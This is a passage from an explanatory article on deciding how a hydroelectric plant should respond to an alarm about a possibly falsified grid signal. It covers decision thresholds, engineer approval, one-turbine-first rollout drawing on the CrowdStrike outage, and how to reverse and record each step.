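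The engineer has extended the hold, which leaves a few minutes for a test. The analyst runs the switch on the plant's simulator, starting from the current water levels. When both turbines switch together, the simulated river falls 12 centimetres in ten minutes, more than the licence allows. When only one switches, it falls 6 centimetres. The simulation can't show whether the signal is false, but the 12-centimetre fall is a reason to change the plan.

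A site without a simulator can use results from earlier trials. NIST's OT guide suggests bench tests or other offline tests where operational and safety requirements make it hard to test procedures on working equipment. Trials should include the conditions in which staff would need the action. If staff have tried local mode only when the river is low, they know little about what happens when the river is high.

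### Which steps to approve in advance

Several of these questions don't depend on the alarm, so engineers can answer them before an incident. They can work out what each action does to the turbines and the river, test it, and decide how staff would undo it. During an incident, they then only have to check the signal, find out whether maintenance is under way, and confirm that the plant is in a state the earlier work covered.

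According to NIST's incident-response guidance, people can choose an action more quickly and easily if they already have criteria and procedures. The OT guide recommends a written plan for each type of incident. It also recommends that operations, engineering and safety staff review each plan, and that the site keep it on paper or on a system that an attacker can't reach.

The decision rule helps to sort the actions:

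| Action | Benefit compared with cost | Threshold | On the alarm alone (10%) | If the second source contradicts the signal (66%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save extra logs | B = 1,000C | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| Hold output for five minutes | B = 20C | 5% | Act | Act |
| Switch to local mode | B = 3C | 25% | Wait | Act if the remaining checks allow it |
| Shut down both turbines | B = C/3 | 75% | Wait | Wait |

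Passing the threshold shows only that acting is better than doing nothing, and checking first might be better still. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore uses two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and tests first only between the two.

Over the year of 583 alarms, the average results for the plant would be:

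| | Act on every alarm | Act only if the second source contradicts the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Hold output (B = 20C) | Gain of 614C | Gain of 1,000C |
| Local mode (B = 3C) | Loss of 355C | Gain of 128C |

These figures assume that waiting for the check loses none of the action's benefit. Checking first is worthwhile for the hold unless the wait loses more than about 38% of the benefit, and for local mode unless it loses more than about 83%. If an attack does its harm evenly over ten minutes and the check takes four, waiting loses 40%, so the control room should hold the output at once and check during the hold.

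Advance approval needs a limit on false alarms. With 57 true alarms a year, precision falls below the hold's 5% threshold once false alarms exceed 1,140 a year, or about three a day. The detector that Koistinen and colleagues trained in 2015 raised false alarms about ten times as often on data from 2017. A similar increase at this plant would cut precision to about 1%, and the plant would have to withdraw the approval until engineers had fixed the detector.

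The table doesn't show whether a person or the software should carry out an approved step. NIST suggests that organisations consider automating some kinds of containment, such as quarantining malware, while also letting staff choose actions manually. The hold is a candidate for automation because it ends by itself after five minutes.

### Approval from someone who knows the process

The analyst now gives the engineer the proposed action, the simulation result, and the evidence from the meter and the dispatcher. NIST's OT guide requires OT security staff to help interpret alerts from network monitoring. Under the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, a tool's recommendations would go through the plant's process for approving changes.

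The engineer can also add facts that neither the tool nor the analyst has. Here, the gates that control water flow into the second turbine stuck twice last week. If they stuck again during the switch, staff would have to close them by hand, so the engineer approves local mode for the first turbine only and keeps the second at its current output.

At an unstaffed plant, the engineer would also have to ask how long someone would take to get there. The OT guide advises operators to allow for this delay when planning responses at remote sites. An action that is easy to undo from inside the plant may be hard to undo from 50 kilometres away, especially if it cuts the remote connection.

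### Why start with one turbine

A security product that changes many live machines at once can disrupt essential services. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. According to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*, the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies.

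This was a faulty update, not a case of the software mistaking normal activity for an attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the updated content as separate from the product's AI models.

The update contained new rules for recognising attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software had never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the software tried to read the missing input, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed. Because part of the software runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

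Several tests had missed the fault. CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases on this type of rule, but all of them, like the rule in a separate stress test, accepted any value for the 21st input. The program that checked new rules before release approved the update because it was written on the assumption that computers would supply all 21 inputs. Several earlier updates of the same type had worked, but that did not show that a rule using the 21st input would work.

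CrowdStrike did not release these rules in stages. If it had started with 1% of the machines that eventually failed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. It would probably have noticed the crashes in time to stop, because each computer crashed the next time Windows reported a relevant message.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check to stop the software reading past the end of the list. It now tests each new rule individually and sends it to a small group first, then to larger groups, pausing in between to look for problems. Customers can choose when and where to install these updates. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of the Windows machines running its software were back online.

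The rules for other suppliers changed too. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the effects. Microsoft is also moving security products out of the kernel and has developed a way to remotely repair machines that can't start. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, Microsoft's David Weston explains that the first groups to receive an update need the right mix of machines, so that suppliers don't make false assumptions about things like hardware. The same caution applies to the plant, because local mode working on the first turbine is weak evidence of how the second turbine's gates will behave.

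Starting small also has drawbacks. It leaves the rest of the system exposed for longer, which in a fast attack can be worse than a mistaken response. At the large Polish plant, for example, blocking the data-wiping program on one computer first would have been a mistake because it would have left the others exposed. A small start also can't reveal problems that appear only at full scale. One plant leaving regulation hardly matters to a large grid, but fifty plants with the same tool leaving in the same minute would.

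### Watching, reversing and recording

Before the switch, the engineer writes down what should happen. The first turbine's output should fall from 12 to 10 megawatts within a minute and then stay between 9.8 and 10.2 megawatts. The river level, measured by a gauge that isn't connected to the plant's network, should fall by no more than 10 centimetres in ten minutes.

Grid frequency was useful for checking the signal, but it would be a poor way to tell whether local mode is working. A 2-megawatt change is far too small to show in the frequency of a large grid, so the frequency would look the same whether the switch succeeded or failed.

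If the turbine's output swings or the river falls too fast, the engineer reverses the switch by returning the turbine, under manual control, to the steady output it had during the hold. The turbine shouldn't follow the signal again, because the signal is probably false. Manual control requires someone on shift who can run the turbine that way. NIST's OT guide similarly advises operators to install software patches only with a recovery plan for the equipment concerned.

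In the invented case, the first turbine settles at 10 megawatts and the river falls by 6 centimetres. Ten minutes later, with a colleague standing by at the gates, the engineer switches the second turbine as well.

Local mode still needs a time limit. NIST's incident-response guidance suggests deciding how long each containment measure may last, such as an emergency workaround that staff must remove within hours. The engineer sets a review for 16:00. Before the plant follows the signal again, the grid company has to find out what falsified it and confirm that the cause is gone. Staff then return the turbines to the signal one at a time while comparing it with the meter.

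Until then, the attacker may still be in the grid company's network, where local mode at one plant has no effect. The grid company will need to warn other plants that receive the signal and check its other systems for signs of the attacker.

The record should include the alarm, the version of the tool, what each check found, who approved the switch and why, and the readings before and after. Under NIST's guidance, it can be a paper logbook, recordings or automatic logs, as long as the site protects it from changes and unauthorised readers. If keeping the record would delay an urgent response or make it less safe, the OT guide suggests reconstructing the details later from logs, video and interviews.

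Staff should record every suggestion, including those they refuse, and update each entry once they know whether there was an attack. After a year with 526 false alarms, the plant could replace the assumed 5% with the actual share of false alarms in which the meter contradicted the signal. It would probably have too few real attacks to test the 90% in the same way, so staff would have to estimate it from exercises with a falsified signal.
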